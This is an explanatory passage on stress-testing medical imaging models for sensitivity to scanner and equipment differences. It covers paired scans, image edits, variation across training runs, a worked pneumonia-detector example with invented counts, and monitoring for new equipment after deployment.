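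The AUC on each scanner is not enough to judge the result. If a new scanner lowers every score by 1 on the log-odds scale, the AUC stays the same, but a patient whose predicted probability of cancer was 50% now gets 27% and may fall below the threshold for further tests. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* cites a controlled study of identical slides on different scanners, in which the accuracy of the models' probabilities varied with the scanner while the AUC stayed largely stable.

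In the lung cancer experiment in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, the researchers added their network to two foundation models, Phikon and Prov-GigaPath. Both then predicted EGFR mutations about equally well, with AUCs of 0.768 and 0.770, but the typical variation in a specimen's score between scanners was 0.121 for Phikon and 0.414 for Prov-GigaPath. Comparing the models by AUC alone would have missed this more than threefold difference in consistency.

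A useful report on a paired test gives three results: the average shift in score from one device to the other, the share of cases whose diagnosis changes at the chosen threshold, and how well the predicted probabilities match the actual disease rates on each device. The average shift alone can hide changed diagnoses. If 6 of 200 slides change from positive to negative on a new scanner and 5 change the other way, the average shift may be close to zero even though 11 patients would have had a different result.

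Besides rescanning slides, researchers can run paired tests by scanning the same volunteers on MRI scanners at different sites, or by reconstructing the same CT scan with two kernels. Repeating an X-ray just to test software is hard to justify because of the radiation, but some patients have a portable and a fixed X-ray within a few hours for medical reasons. Those patients are a selected group, and their condition may have changed between the two images.

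### Editing the images

When a second scan isn't possible, researchers can edit the image. DeGrave and colleagues tested COVID-19 detectors this way by swapping the letters that mark left and right. A full stress test would apply the same edit to a large sample of diseased and healthy images and report how many diagnoses change.

Masking the letters and printed text is a good starting point, but a model may react to the black square because it never encountered one in training. Researchers therefore need a control in which they cover a patch of the same size elsewhere in the background. They also need to mask every image. If only one hospital's images contain text and only those are masked, the model can use the mask to identify the hospital, just as it could use the text.

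A change of display window is more realistic, because hospital software does it routinely. The window determines which raw values appear as shades of grey:

grey = [v − (c − w/2)] / w

Windowing converts a raw pixel value v to a grey level of (v − c)/w + 0.5, where c is the centre of the window and w is its width. Results below 0 become black and results above 1 become white. With a centre of 2,000, a pixel with a value of 2,500 has a grey level of 0.67 when the width is 3,000 and 0.75 when it is 2,000, though nothing about the patient has changed. A model whose diagnosis changes between two windows that a radiologist would accept has a weakness that the hospital can expect to encounter in practice. The test should use only windows that a radiologist would accept, since one that turns the lungs completely black removes the evidence of disease.

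Researchers can also add noise, blur or compression to imitate other equipment. These edits are easy to make and to repeat at several strengths, but switching detectors changes grain, contrast and sharpness together. Passing the edited tests one by one is therefore weaker evidence that a model is robust than passing a test on paired scans. Edits also test only the cues someone thought of.

### Why one training run isn't enough

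Two models can have the same accuracy on ordinary test images but behave differently on unfamiliar equipment. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* when it can produce many models that are equally good on data like the training data but differ in other ways. Small random choices, such as the starting values of the weights, determine which of these models the procedure produces.

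The researchers tested this with a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained it ten times on the same images from the United States and India, changing only the random starting values in the last stage of training. They tested all ten versions on four camera types that appeared in the training data and a fifth that did not. The AUC varied more between versions on the new camera than on the standard test set. The new camera had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, so some extra variation was expected by chance, but the difference was still significant in a test that accounted for the sample sizes (one-sided P = 0.007). Two versions had almost identical calibration (the match between predicted probabilities and actual disease rates) on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the fifth.

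The effect is easier to measure on everyday photographs, because test sets are much larger. The researchers trained 50 copies of the same network to recognise objects. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.001 on ordinary photographs and 0.024 on heavily pixelated ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs only weakly predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones. Choosing the copy with the best ordinary test score is therefore not a reliable way to get a robust one.

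The result was more mixed for skin photographs. Ten versions of a model for skin conditions varied more within some skin types than overall, but chance could explain this for all except type IV on the Fitzpatrick scale of skin colour (P = 0.03). The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory.

If 30% of a method's training runs fail a scanner test, a developer who tests only one has a 70% chance of seeing a pass. The chance that all runs pass falls to 17% with five runs and about 3% with ten. A hospital that buys a finished model still needs to test the exact version it will use, because good average results from ten other runs don't guarantee that this one will pass. It also needs to repeat the test after every update, even if the company only retrained the model.

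Developers can reasonably train ten versions of a model and keep the one that does best on an unseen scanner. That version's score will be too optimistic, though, because they used the scanner to choose it, so they would need another unseen scanner for the final test.

### An example with invented counts

Suppose a hospital group is developing a pneumonia detector. All the numbers in this example are invented. The training data contain 10,000 chest X-rays:

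| Equipment | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Portable | 600 | 1,400 |
| Fixed | 400 | 7,600 |

Portable units supplied 60% of the images with pneumonia and 15.6% of those without. Unit type alone would predict pneumonia with an AUC of 0.72. A classifier trained separately on patients with and without pneumonia identifies portable images with a balanced accuracy of 0.97. Unit type needs a stress test because it can be identified from the images and is associated with the diagnosis.

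The developers set the decision threshold, then collect 500 new images for each of the four groups. In practice, the rarest group determines how many images they have to search. Only 5% of patients on fixed units have pneumonia, so finding 500 with the disease takes about 10,000 images. The developers decide beforehand that the model passes if, for both sensitivity and false positive rate, the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference between portable and fixed units lies within ±10 percentage points. The size of an acceptable gap is a medical judgement because it depends on what happens to patients who get a wrong result.

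| Equipment | Pneumonia, flagged | Pneumonia, missed | No pneumonia, flagged | No pneumonia, cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | 450 | 50 | 200 | 300 |
| Fixed | 350 | 150 | 50 | 450 |

The sensitivity is 90% on portable units and 70% on fixed ones. The false positive rate is 40% and 10%. The interval for a difference between two rates r₁ and r₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ images, is approximately

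r₁ − r₂ ± 1.96 √[r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂]

This gives gaps of 20 points (15 to 25) in sensitivity and 30 points (25 to 35) in false positives, and the model fails on both.

The model would have looked better on an ordinary test set with the same mix as the training data. Its overall sensitivity would be 82%, and its false positive rate would be 14.7% because most patients without pneumonia had fixed images, on which the model rarely raised a false alarm. But doctors who care for the sickest patients would still get a false alarm for two in five of their patients without pneumonia.

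Sensitivity and the false positive rate are both higher on portable units, so the model may be adding to the score of every portable image. Blur alone would more often lower sensitivity. But more severe illness among patients imaged on portable units could also raise both rates, so the developers should match the groups on a measure of severity, such as whether the patient is on a ventilator, before they attribute the difference to the equipment.

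Suppose they then retrain the model on data with equal pneumonia rates for both types of unit. On portable images, it flags 410 of the 500 patients with pneumonia and 90 of the 500 without. On fixed images, it flags 400 and 75. The gaps are 2 points (−3 to 7) for patients with pneumonia and 3 points (−2 to 8) for those without, so this version passes. With only 100 images in each group, the same rates would have given an interval of −7 to 13 points for the false positives. That interval would be too wide to pass, but it would not be evidence of a problem.

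To allow for underspecification, the developers would train the new version five times and require every run to pass. They would also need to check that it still detects pneumonia well enough, because a model that flags patients at random would have equal rates on both types of unit.

### Monitoring new images after deployment

A stress test covers only the equipment that existed when the test was designed. Hospitals later buy new machines, update software and change protocols, often without telling the people responsible for the model. The signatures that let a network recognise a scanner can also help detect these changes.

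The simplest monitor is a filter that accepts only the type of image the model was tested on, like the PA classifier that Nguyen and colleagues placed in front of their system in Vietnam. An ordinary scanner classifier is less suitable for spotting a new machine because it has to assign every image to a scanner from its training data, and it may do so with high confidence even when the image comes from an unknown one. A better approach is to measure how far the image's embedding lies from those of the tested scanners and flag images beyond a certain distance. Another is to run several versions of the diagnostic model and flag images on which they disagree. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* notes that such groups of models detect unfamiliar inputs effectively.

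The distance threshold determines the number of false alarms. If a hospital sets it so that 1% of familiar images exceed it, a department that takes 200 X-rays a day should expect two flags on a normal day. Eight or more would occur by chance on only about one day in a thousand, so that many flags are a good reason to ask whether someone has installed a new detector. Counting flags separately for each machine would reveal a change in one room that might not show in the total.

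A flag means the image is unfamiliar, and the diagnosis may still be correct. While the hospital runs a small paired or matched test on the new scanner, it could send flagged images to a radiologist without the model's result. If the model passes, the hospital can add the scanner to the familiar group.

Some harmful changes don't trigger alerts for unfamiliar images. Suppose a model has learned that portable images often show pneumonia, and the hospital starts using its portable units for routine checks in an outpatient clinic. Every image looks familiar, but the association the model relies on no longer holds. To catch this, the hospital also has to track how often the model reports pneumonia on each type of unit and compare a sample of its results with confirmed diagnoses.
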